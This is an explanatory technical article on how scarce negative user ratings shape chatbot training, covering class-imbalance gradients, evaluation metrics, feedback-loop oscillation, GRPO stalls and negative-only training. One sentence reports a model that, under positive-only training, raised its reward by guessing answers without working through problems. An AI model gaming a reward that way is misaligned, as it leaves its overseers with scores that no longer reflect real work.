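A neural network learns in small steps along the gradient, the direction in which its loss changes fastest. For a single rating, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the predicted log-odds is *p* − *y*, where *p* is the predicted probability of a thumbs-up and *y* is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. When *p* is 0.99 for every reply, each thumbs-up contributes −0.01 and each thumbs-down +0.99. Over 10,000 ratings, the 9,900 positives add up to −99 and the 100 negatives to +99. These sums cancel, so the gradient no longer moves the constant prediction up or down.

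Any further learning has to come from differences between replies. Suppose the predictor can use one feature, which equals 1 if the reply contradicts the user's message and 0 otherwise. If the feature's weight starts at zero, its average gradient is

*b*(1 − *b*) × (*m*₋ − *m*₊)

where *m*₋ and *m*₊ are the averages of the feature among disliked and liked replies. If half of the disliked replies and a tenth of the liked ones contain a contradiction, the gradient is 0.1 at a base rate of 50% and 0.004 at 99%. The feature is equally informative in both cases, but the push to use it is 25 times weaker.

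Even on ordinary data, networks go through a stage of predicting the same value for every input. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved that simple linear networks with an adjustable constant term first match the average label and only later learn to distinguish inputs. They saw the same order in image-recognition networks and found signs of it in people who learned a categorisation task over three days. A collapsed predictor may therefore have never got past this stage, or have fallen back to it.

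How long a network keeps predicting only the common class depends on the imbalance. In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022) trained a classifier on data with 60 examples of one class for each example of the other. Within the first pass through the data, its recall (the share of a class it correctly identifies) rose to 1 for the common class and fell to 0 for the rare one. After about 200 passes, it had still not begun to learn the rare class. They expect this delay to grow in proportion to the imbalance, because the common class's gradient has to shrink by a similar factor before the rare class has much influence.

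Small batches make the problem worse. With a base rate of 99%, a random batch of 32 ratings contains no thumbs-down about 72% of the time, and every such batch pushes up the predicted probability of approval. When a batch does contain negatives, there are usually only one or two, so their gradient reflects the peculiarities of those replies. Francazi and colleagues found that this noise in the gradient's direction hindered learning of the rare class even after they had corrected for the gradient's size.

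Longer training may not solve the problem. Ismail (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, found that networks eventually learned the rare examples in their training data, but largely by memorising them, so the learning did not carry over to test data.

The weak gradient probably matters less for a modern language model than for a network trained by plain gradient descent. Language models are commonly trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's steps according to the recent size of its gradients. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) showed in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that gradient descent learns infrequent words slowly and that this problem is much smaller with Adam.

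But no optimiser can add negative examples. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) proves that when one class is rare, the error in the fitted weights shrinks with the square root of the number of rare examples, regardless of the total. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends the result to nonlinear models. For example, with 9,900 positives and 100 negatives, an analyst can estimate how disliked replies differ from liked ones about as precisely as with 400 ratings split evenly, and collecting ten times as many positives would hardly improve the estimate.

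### How 99% accuracy can hide a useless predictor

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is the wrong measure for such a predictor. *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving* gives the standard warning that always choosing the majority class is 99% accurate when that class makes up 99% of the data. The next table compares this strategy with a useful, hypothetical predictor on 10,000 ratings, of which 100 are thumbs-down. The useful predictor flags 370 replies as likely to get a thumbs-down and is right about 70 of them.

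| Measure | Always predicts thumbs-up | Flags 370 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 96.7% |
| Recall on negatives | 0% | 70% |
| Recall on positives | 100% | 97.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 83.5% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.50 | 0.835 |
| Share of flags that are right | no flags | 18.9% |

Accuracy ranks the useless predictor first. Recall on negatives exposes it at once, and so does balanced accuracy, the mean of the two recalls. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen liked reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen disliked one, with ties counted as half. A constant predictor always ties, so it scores 0.5 at any base rate. (For a predictor that gives only two different scores, AUC equals balanced accuracy, hence the match in the table.)

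Recall can also understate what a predictor has learned. Suppose a predictor gives every liked reply a 99.1% chance of approval and every disliked one 90%. With a cut-off of 50%, it never predicts a thumbs-down, so its recall on negatives is zero and its balanced accuracy is 50%. Yet it ranks every liked reply above every disliked one, so its AUC is 1. Training on a predictor's scores uses this ordering, so AUC is the better test for a reward model, while recall is better for a filter with a fixed cut-off.

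Specialists disagree about whether AUC is enough. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can look deceptively good on imbalanced data, and prefer plots of precision, the share of flags that are right. Four in five flags from the useful predictor above are false alarms, which illustrates their concern. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute that the area under the precision-recall curve is generally better, and show that it can unduly favour improvements in groups where the class of interest is more common. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* defends ROC curves, arguing that they don't depend on the class balance.

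That independence is a considerable advantage in a retraining loop. If recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, the useful predictor's precision falls from 72% when a tenth of ratings are negative to 19% when a hundredth are. A team that tracked precision alone would think its predictor had become worse when only the chatbot had changed. Precision is still worth reporting if people have to read the flagged replies.

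The test set also needs enough negatives for any of these measures to be reliable. A measured recall of 70% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 negatives and about 14 points with 10 negatives.

### A two-round cycle

A simple model shows how a failing predictor can make a chatbot swing between good and bad. The first chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly. Each round collects 1,000 ratings, all accurate, and training uses only the latest round. If at least 20 of the ratings are negative, the new chatbot answers 99% of questions correctly. Otherwise, accuracy falls to 30%, roughly the level of the failed networks in 2016.

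| Round | Negatives among 1,000 ratings | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 700 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 700 | 0.99 |

After the first round, the chatbot alternates between the two levels and averages 64.5% accuracy. If the operator had stopped retraining after round 1, accuracy would have stayed at 99%.

Random variation barely changes this pattern. A chatbot with 99% accuracy makes 10 mistakes per 1,000 replies on average, and the probability that it makes 20 or more is about 0.3%. But if the threshold were 10, it would make that many slightly more than half the time, and good and bad rounds would alternate irregularly.

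If learning depends on the *number* of negatives, the cycle occurs only when old data is discarded. An operator who kept all the ratings would still have the 200 negatives from round 1, and accuracy would stay at 0.99. Collecting more ratings per round would also help, since 2,000 ratings at 99% accuracy contain 20 negatives on average. If learning depends instead on the *share* of negatives, with a threshold of 2%, keeping old data would only postpone the cycle, because the accumulating positives would dilute the negatives. The first collapse would come in round 20 and the next in round 89. Collecting more ratings per round would make no difference in this case.

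The collapse also depends on the abrupt threshold. Suppose the error rate instead fell smoothly, as 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of negatives. Starting from the same 200 negatives, successive rounds would contain about 28, 75, 46, 59 and 52. The swings would die out, and accuracy would settle near 94.6%. The chatbot would be somewhat worse than it could be, but it wouldn't collapse.

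Whether the loop settles or keeps swinging depends on how many mistakes each extra negative prevents. If *N* is the number of ratings per round and *A*(*n*) is the accuracy after training on *n* negatives, the next round has *N*(1 − *A*(*n*)) negatives. When *A* is a smooth curve, there is one balance point, where a round produces as many negatives as it used. The loop settles there if, near that point, one extra negative in training prevents less than one mistake in the next round. If it prevents more than one, the loop moves away from the balance point and keeps swinging. When errors fall as a power of *n*, the border between these cases is where doubling the negatives halves the errors. The square-root learner's errors fall more slowly than that, so its loop settles.

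Whether real learners have thresholds is less certain than the arithmetic. *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* (2023) describes a "learning frontier", a boundary set by sample size and the rare class's share, below which estimation fails. But this result describes what happens as samples grow very large and doesn't give a number such as 20. The square-root law for rare events suggests a gradual decline. The abrupt collapses of 2016 are the best evidence for a threshold, but they come from one small network.

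Medical statisticians have found the same dynamics in risk scores. If doctors act on a score and prevent the illness it predicts, patients who were at high risk turn out healthy, and *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes such a score as a victim of its own success. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed what happens when statisticians refit the score on only the latest data. In their example, vaccination makes the risk of influenza look low, and a naively updated score then makes the vaccine seem unnecessary. In their model, a higher score always leads to a lower observed risk. They proved that the scores end up alternating between two values if, at the point where refitting would leave the score unchanged, a small increase in the score lowers the next score by at least as much.

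### The theory of repeated retraining

Computer scientists study such loops under the name performative prediction, which covers models whose use changes the data they will next meet. The founding work is by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, ℓ(*z*; θ) for its loss on an example *z*, and *D*(θ) for the distribution of examples that arises once people use the model. Retraining then follows the rule

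θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over examples *z* from *D*(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it gives rise to returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data shift when the model changes. The distance between two data distributions may be at most ε times the distance between the parameters of the models that give rise to them. Distance between distributions here means how far, on average, one would have to move the examples to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness, β, limits how fast the loss's gradient changes as the parameters or the example change. The strong convexity, γ, is the minimum amount by which the loss must curve upwards in every direction, which ensures that it has exactly one minimum.

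Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. If it is 1 or more, retraining can fail to converge. Retraining can also fail to converge if the loss isn't smooth or strongly convex, however weak the feedback is.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that predicts a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so retraining produces the predictions 1, 0, 1, 0 without end. The two-round thumbs cycle also has no stable point, since 20 or more negatives lead to 10 in the next round and fewer than 20 lead to 700. In their example, the outcomes change abruptly with the prediction, whereas in the thumbs cycle the number of negatives changes smoothly with accuracy and the trained model changes abruptly when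 that number crosses 20. Smoothness and strong convexity together limit how much a small change in the data can change the trained model, so they rule out such a learner unless γ is very small compared with β.

Neural chatbots do not meet these conditions because their loss is not convex in the parameters, let alone strongly convex, and many different parameter settings give identical replies. Even logistic regression comes closer to violating the condition as ratings become one-sided. Near the constant prediction, the curvature of cross-entropy is proportional to *b*(1 − *b*), the same factor that weakens the gradient. With β unchanged, moving from a base rate of 50% to 99% makes the local limit on ε about 25 times stricter, unless a penalty on large weights adds curvature.

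Sensitivity is harder to judge, and nobody seems to have measured ε for a deployed chatbot. A chatbot that samples its replies from a probability distribution changes its behaviour gradually as its parameters change. One that always gives the most probable reply can change abruptly when a different reply becomes the most probable. Li and colleagues had their learner choose answers in this second way, except when it explored.

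The main theorem also doesn't account for the shortage of negative ratings. It assumes that each round trains on the whole distribution *D*(θ), which amounts to having infinitely many ratings, so there would be plenty of negative ones even if they made up only one percent. Perdomo and colleagues also give a version for finite samples, but its condition is twice as strict, and the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the number of values that describe one example. The required number would be extremely large for conversations, which take many values to describe.

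The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge when any of the three assumptions fails. It won't necessarily oscillate either, and the theory neither predicts nor rules out a collapse in chatbots.

### Later results on retraining

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) loosens the earlier assumptions by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters, so the loss need not be convex in the parameters. Each round of retraining must still find the exact minimum. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest converges on a wider class of problems, and can converge faster. This is consistent with the role of discarded data in the two-round cycle.

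Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, allow the data to respond to the model in any way, including abruptly. They require only that the loss is convex and that the operator can deploy a random mixture of models. The 1, 0, 1, 0 example shows why mixing helps. If half of the predictions are exactly 0.5 and the rest are just below it, outcomes of 0 and 1 are equally common, and the best prediction for such data is again 0.5. But the method needs a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Farina and Perdomo note that a large platform may deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year, which is far too few to use their method on a chatbot with billions of parameters.

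In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that the outcome is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the real quality of an item, and *k* times the model's own prediction. With squared error as the loss and a penalty of strength δ on large predictions, each round of retraining multiplies the deviation from the stable point by *k*/(1 + δ). A negative *k* means that predictions push the outcome in the opposite direction, as when a forecast of a clear road sends all drivers there and congests it. With *k* = −1.2 and no penalty, an initial deviation of 1 becomes −1.2, then 1.44, and the swings keep growing. A penalty of δ = 0.5 changes the factor to −0.8, so the swings shrink toward zero. Without the penalty, the same recursion holds for cross-entropy if the model's influence acts on the log-odds.

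Hardt's result suggests that penalizing extreme predictions might stabilize a feedback predictor that swings between rounds. But it also assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't address the shortage of negative ratings. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) studies the effect of limited samples, and its applications include language models that learn from their own output. The main difficulty is that uncertainty carries over between rounds, because an error in one round's model changes the data for the next.

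The closest experiment with language models, in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), found no collapse. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected judgements on a 410-million-parameter model's replies, trained a new reward model on those judgements, and then trained the language model to score well on it. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges. The small reward models became more reliable over the rounds, although the gains mostly levelled off after the third, and pooling data from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. However, the judge compared pairs of replies, so negative examples could not run short.

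## What scarce negatives do when the chatbot is updated directly

Developers can also train the chatbot directly on the ratings, without a feedback predictor. Few of these methods collapse just because thumbs-down ratings run out. Imitating liked replies still works, though it tends to narrow the range of answers. Policy-gradient updates shrink as errors disappear, so learning stalls. Losses that make disliked replies less likely can ruin a model, usually by penalizing a few replies too heavily. A shortage of negatives causes this only if engineers repeat the remaining ones or give them more weight.

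### Repeating the replies that users liked

Reward-based imitation doesn't use thumbs-down ratings, so a shortage of them doesn't affect it. Suppose a chatbot gives good answer A 50% of the time, good answer B 30% and a wrong answer 20%. If users like the two good answers at the same rate and never like the wrong one, then with unlimited data the next version gives A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. It no longer gives the wrong answer, but it hasn't learned any new good answers.

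In practice, users don't press thumbs-up equally often on all good answers. Suppose two correct answers, A and B, start out equally common, and users like 2% of the A replies and 1% of the B replies. The odds in favour of A then double with each round of training on the latest likes, reaching 1,024 to 1 after ten rounds. Answers can also disappear by chance. An answer that accounts for 1% of liked replies has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and once the model stops giving it, users can't rate it.

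*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) raises the same concern about rejection sampling, in which developers train the model on only the highest-scoring of several replies. Over repeated rounds, the model may converge on whatever patterns score highest.

A narrower model can still be accurate. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a method trained only on correct answers matched or beat several more complicated ones. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) tested imitation with live users in a game where a person described abstract shapes and an 8-billion-parameter model selected them. The original version of the model then classified whether each move had been right, based on the person's later messages. After three rounds with six variants, the team continued only the best,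 which imitated moves that had received positive feedback. Its success rate rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds.

### How the policy-gradient update shrinks

Policy-gradient methods raise or lower the probability of a rated reply according to its reward minus a baseline, often the average reward. Take a model with one good and one bad answer. Let *p* be the probability of the good answer and θ its log-odds, and let the rewards be 1 and 0. A small increase in θ changes the log-probability of the good answer at a rate of 1 − *p* and that of the bad answer at a rate of −*p*. With baseline *b*, the expected update to θ is therefore

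*p* × (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*) × (0 − *b*)(−*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*)

The baseline cancels out. The expected update is 0.25 at 50% accuracy, 0.09 at 90% and 0.0099 at 99%.

The baseline does affect how much good and bad ratings each contribute to the update. If it equals the average reward *p*, a good reply contributes (1 − *p*)² and a bad one *p*². At 99% accuracy, these contributions are 0.0001 and 0.98, so bad replies make up 1% of the data but supply 99% of the expected update. A batch of 100 ratings has a 37% chance of containing no bad replies, in which case its total update is 0.01, compared with an average of 0.99.

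This is a stall, and in the two-answer model it is harmless. The update shrinks gradually, and there is no threshold below which a good chatbot suddenly becomes a bad one. But progress becomes very slow. With a fixed step size, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as many updates as cutting it from 10% to 1%.

Without a baseline, a model that makes no mistakes keeps changing. Each thumbs-up raises the probability of the liked reply and lowers that of other good replies. These updates average out to zero, but chance can gradually favour a few answers, much as it can in imitation. A baseline of 1 would reduce each update to zero.

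In the two-answer model, the average update is the same whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 0 and −1. But when *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) switched from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1, Llama and Qwen language models failed to learn, and their average reward stayed near −1. A likely reason is that a language model has a vast number of possible replies, so making one bad reply less likely may make another bad reply more likely. The two-answer model leaves out this danger because lowering the probability of its only bad answer always raises the probability of the good one.

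### When all eight answers are right

Many developers train models on mathematics with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model answers each question several times, a program marks the answers, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers are right, none is above or below average, so the group doesn't update the model.

For a group of eight, the probability of this is *p*⁸. The last column of the table gives the average number of groups needed to find one with both right and wrong answers.

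| Accuracy | Expected update, *p*(1 − *p*) | All eight right | Groups per mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.1600 | 17% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0.0900 | 43% | 1.8 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 66% | 3.0 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 92% | 12.9 |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 99% | 125 |

These figures assume that all questions are equally hard. If the model always solves half of them and solves the rest 80% of the time, its accuracy is still 90%, but 58% of groups contain only right answers. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the same arithmetic to Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. With groups of eight, 44% of groups would give no update because their answers were all right or all wrong. With groups of 64, 17% still would give none.

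GRPO normally divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick show that, for very large groups, this changes the size of the update from *p*(1 − *p*) to its square root. As accuracy rises from 50% to 99%, the update then falls fivefold instead of 25-fold. But most of that advantage disappears in small groups. By their formula, the average update with groups of eight falls from 0.464 to 0.026 over the same range, or 18-fold.

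### Dynamic sampling and its alternatives

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced a remedy called dynamic sampling. The trainer discards every group in which the answers are all right or all wrong, then samples more questions until the batch is full. The team found that the share of all-right groups kept rising during training, which left fewer useful questions in each batch. When they added dynamic sampling to a system that already had several other improvements, its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50.

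Dynamic sampling needs more samples as the model improves. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, it learned fastest but drew 3.5 times as many samples. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that if a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, getting both a right and a wrong answer takes an average of 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1 attempts, which is 3 at 50% accuracy, about 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Its alternative samples one answer per question and chooses questions with very high or very low success rates less often.

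The benefit isn't consistent either. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with groups of eight held back further gains after accuracy peaked. It suggests that the filter may remove all the correct answers and leave only inferior ones to compare. The original rule discards whole groups, so the result may reflect a different implementation.

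Some later methods choose questions more carefully. *ReNCE* (2026) trains only on questions that the model currently gets wrong at least half the time, and permanently drops those with a success rate above 80%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) spends more samples on harder questions, so that a rare success is more likely to appear. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict which questions will produce mixed groups later in training. It briefly trains a trial model on 512 questions, compares success rates before and after, and favours questions whose success rates are moving away from 0% without approaching 100%. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of mixed groups from 45.8% to 60.7% and accuracy on mathematics tests from 0.377 to 0.395. Dynamic sampling alone reached an accuracy of 0.385, and the two methods together reached 0.401. The trial increased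 the number of sampled answers by 14.7%.

Other methods extract an update even from groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several, including RL-ZVP, which bases the update on how uncertain the model was about each token (a word or word fragment). These methods keep training going, but a group with only right answers still contains no information about mistakes.

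### A live chatbot rarely gets a group

Group methods suit mathematics better than thumbs ratings because a program can score any number of answers to the same problem. A chatbot user normally sees one reply and may not rate it. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) studies a setting closer to this, with one answer per question in each round and the raw reward as the only signal. To form a group from a user's message, developers would have to generate more replies and have a reward model score them. A reward model trained on thumbs ratings may have learned little about bad replies if nearly all of those ratings were positive.

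When a reward model scores the replies, a shortage of errors almost never leaves a group without an update, because the scores are rarely identical. Suppose that of eight good replies, four score 0.991 and four score 0.989. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are +1 and −1, as if four had been right and four wrong. If the difference is only noise in the reward model, GRPO trains the chatbot on that noise as strongly as it would on real errors. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, which would keep the update small.

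### Training on only successes or only failures

Several experiments have shown what each kind of example contributes by removing the other. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight answers to each. One version learned only from correct answers, and another only from wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and the percentage solved in at least one of 256 attempts. The second measure rewards variety.

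| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 | AMC23, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

Training only on correct answers improved the model's first attempt but made it less likely than before training to find a solution when given many attempts. Training only on wrong answers improved the first attempt about as much without this loss. The AIME figures are less reliable because that test has only 30 problems, so a difference of ten percentage points is three problems.

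Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how each update redistributes probability. Rewarding a sampled token raises its probability and lowers that of every alternative, including other correct ones. Penalising a sampled token lowers its probability and spreads the lost probability over the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were. The penalties for a particular mistake end once the model no longer makes it.

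That last property matters most for an improving chatbot, and one of the paper's results supports it. Qwen3-4B, trained only on its wrong answers, solved 94.0% of MATH test problems on the first attempt and 98.0% within 64 attempts. Training had not broken down, even though wrong answers had become fairly rare by then. Training the same model only on correct answers did not improve it.

But negative-only training can harm some models. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models. Training on only positive or only negative examples improved Qwen2.5-7B-Math, though less than training on both, and harmed a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. With Qwen3-8B-Base, positive-only training sharply lowered the reward at first, but the reward recovered when the model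 learned to guess answers without working through the problem. Negative-only training made no steady progress, and the model eventually produced garbled text. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It found that negative-only training works when the model is already strong at the task, but that positive-only training is more dependable when the model is weak.

The studies agree more closely about diversity. Researchers often measure it by entropy, which is high when a model spreads probability over many tokens and low when it favours a few. *EntroPIC* (2025) proves that when rewards take two values and the average advantage is zero, policy-gradient training on positives alone lowers entropy and training on negatives alone raises it.

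In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on open-ended medical questions, which are closer to ordinary chatbot use than questions with a single right answer. On one test set, a language model judged the positive-only version's reasoning to be the best, scoring it 0.783, compared with 0.544 for the negative-only version and 0.649 for the combined version. But the positive-only version's answers overlapped least with the reference answers, scoring 0.147, compared with 0.194 and 0.186. When they kept positives at full weight and gave negatives a fifth of that weight or less, entropy fell rapidly and answers became shorter, as in positive-only training.

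This suggests that a growing surplus of positives could narrow a chatbot's range of answers well before its negatives run out. These experiments don't fully match a real shortage, though, because the researchers removed or down-weighted negatives while the model was still making mistakes, whereas a chatbot with few negatives may have few mistakes left to correct. Zeng and colleagues also counted an answer as negative whenever it scored below the average of its group, so negatives remain available as long as some answers in a group score better than others.

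### Pushing down bad replies without damaging the model

The simplest way to learn from a thumbs-down is to lower the log-probability of the disliked reply. As a probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so training can always improve its objective by making a nearly impossible reply even less likely. Because the same parameters produce all replies, these updates eventually change good replies too.

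Unlikelihood losses avoid this by minimising −ln(1 − π), where π is the probability of an unwanted token. This loss cannot fall below zero, which it reaches when π is zero. Zhu and colleagues instead penalise π itself. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes down the token's score, which the model converts into a probability.

| Quantity to minimise | Push on the score | π = 0.99 | π = 0.5 | π = 0.01 |
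|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln π | 1 − π | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| −ln(1 − π), unlikelihood | π | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| π | π(1 − π) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The unlimited loss pushes hardest on tokens to which the model already gives almost no probability. Unlikelihood pushes only weakly on those tokens, but it pushes hardest on the ones the model is most confident about. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that these are often prepositions, punctuation and parts of fixed phrases. If a chatbot wrongly writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, it may be nearly certain of the word "of" and much less certain of "Sydney". A thumbs-down doesn't identify the wrong word, so unlikelihood can penalise "of" more heavily and make the model less fluent. Penalising π itself pushes only weakly on tokens whose probability is close to either zero or one.

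Unlimited losses can severely damage a model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) studied attempts to make models forget certain texts by lowering the texts' log-probability. The models soon became useless and produced gibberish. In *DISPO* (2026), accuracy and answer length both collapsed after the removal of a limit on how far training could suppress already unlikely tokens.

Losses that compare a preferred reply with a rejected one can also have this effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) examined direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to widen the gap in log-probability between the two. In a model with 410 million parameters, the log-probability of rejected replies fell by 26.35 and that of preferred replies fell by 11.90. The gap widened as intended, but the preferred replies became roughly 150,000 times less likely.

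Fresh ratings are safer than old ones. When a bad reply becomes rare, the current model seldom gives it, so it seldom receives another penalty. But training can reuse a stored thumbs-down however unlikely the reply has become. *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) describes an agent that followed written instructions in a game while users pressed positive and negative buttons. Each update was multiplied by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the user saw it, with a maximum of 1. If a bad action's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.005, its penalty shrinks to a hundredth. The share of instructions the agent carried out correctly rose by 15.4 percentage points over 11 rounds. Chen and colleagues used a similar correction for negative examples and also gave them a reward of only −0.1, compared with +1 for positives.

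None of these limits can correct a mistaken rating. If nearly all thumbs-down on a very accurate chatbot go to good replies, as the BlenderBot 3 estimates suggest, making every disliked reply less likely would mostly suppress good answers.

### DIRECTOR and the methods of 2022

An older design, DIRECTOR, uses negative examples without directly lowering their probability in the language model. It has two outputs that share the same network. One predicts the next token and learns only from good text. The other, a classifier, learns from good and bad examples to estimate whether each possible token would lead to an acceptable reply. The chatbot combines the two probabilities when it chooses a token.

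*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) compared DIRECTOR with two methods that used a separate reward model. In reranking, the chatbot generated several replies and sent the one that the reward model scored highest. Reward-based learning trained the chatbot to imitate such replies. Crowdworkers talked to the chatbots and marked each reply as satisfactory or not.

| Method, binary feedback only | BlenderBot 2, good replies | SeeKeR, good replies |
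|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Reward-based learning | 36.4% | not tested with people |
| Reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |

DIRECTOR gave the largest share of good replies with both chatbots, but it did not improve crowdworkers' final ratings of whole conversations. Those ratings went from 3.09 to 3.07 out of 5 for BlenderBot 2 and from 3.52 to 3.48 for SeeKeR. When crowdworkers gave more detailed feedback by also identifying faulty searches or overlooked search results, DIRECTOR's share of good replies rose to 47.0% for BlenderBot 2 and 59.1% for SeeKeR.

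The team had plenty of negative examples, since only 52% of the chatbot's replies in the first round of training data and 56% in the second were good. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method works best when negatives are scarce. With few negatives, DIRECTOR's classifier would probably have the same problem as any feedback predictor and end up labeling nearly every token as good. The chatbot would then choose its words almost as if the classifier were absent, so it would lose the benefit of negative feedback, but its ordinary language prediction would remain largely intact.

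## Balancing positive and negative examples

When thumbs-down ratings are scarce, developers can sample or weight the ratings so that positives and negatives have about equal influence on training. This balancing is easy to do, and it stops a feedback predictor from scoring well by predicting approval every time. But it adds no new complaints, and it amplifies mistaken ones along with real ones. If complaints are concentrated in certain kinds of task, balancing can also reward a predictor for recognising the task and ignoring the quality of the reply.

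### Sampling and weighting

If a round of deployment yields 950 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down ratings, the ratio is 19 to 1. The Claude ratings that Sharma and colleagues sampled for October 2025 had about five positives for each negative.

Balanced sampling makes training use positive and negative ratings about equally often. For each place in a batch, the program chooses "positive" or "negative" with equal probability, then picks a rating of that kind at random. With 950 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, by the time the program has drawn 950 positives, it has also drawn about 950 negatives, so it has used each thumbs-down about 19 times. Developers can instead discard 900 of the thumbs-up and train on 50 ratings of each kind.

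Class weights leave the sampling alone and multiply the loss on each rating by a constant. The usual choice is the inverse-frequency weight, which is the total number of ratings divided by twice the number in the class:

weight of a thumbs-up = 1,000 / (2 × 950) ≈ 0.53

weight of a thumbs-down = 1,000 / (2 × 50) = 10

Each class then has a total weight of 500. The best single probability to predict for every reply is now 50%, which gives an average loss of 0.693 nats instead of 0.199. The initial gradient on the weight of an informative feature becomes about five times larger, because the factor *b*(1 − *b*) rises from 0.0475 to 0.25.

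On average, class weights and repeated sampling push the model in the same direction, but weights make individual training steps more erratic. A random batch of 32 ratings has a 19% chance of containing no thumbs-down, and the next batch may contain two or three, each with a weight of 10. Repeated sampling puts about 16 thumbs-down ratings in every batch, although they all come from the same 50 replies.

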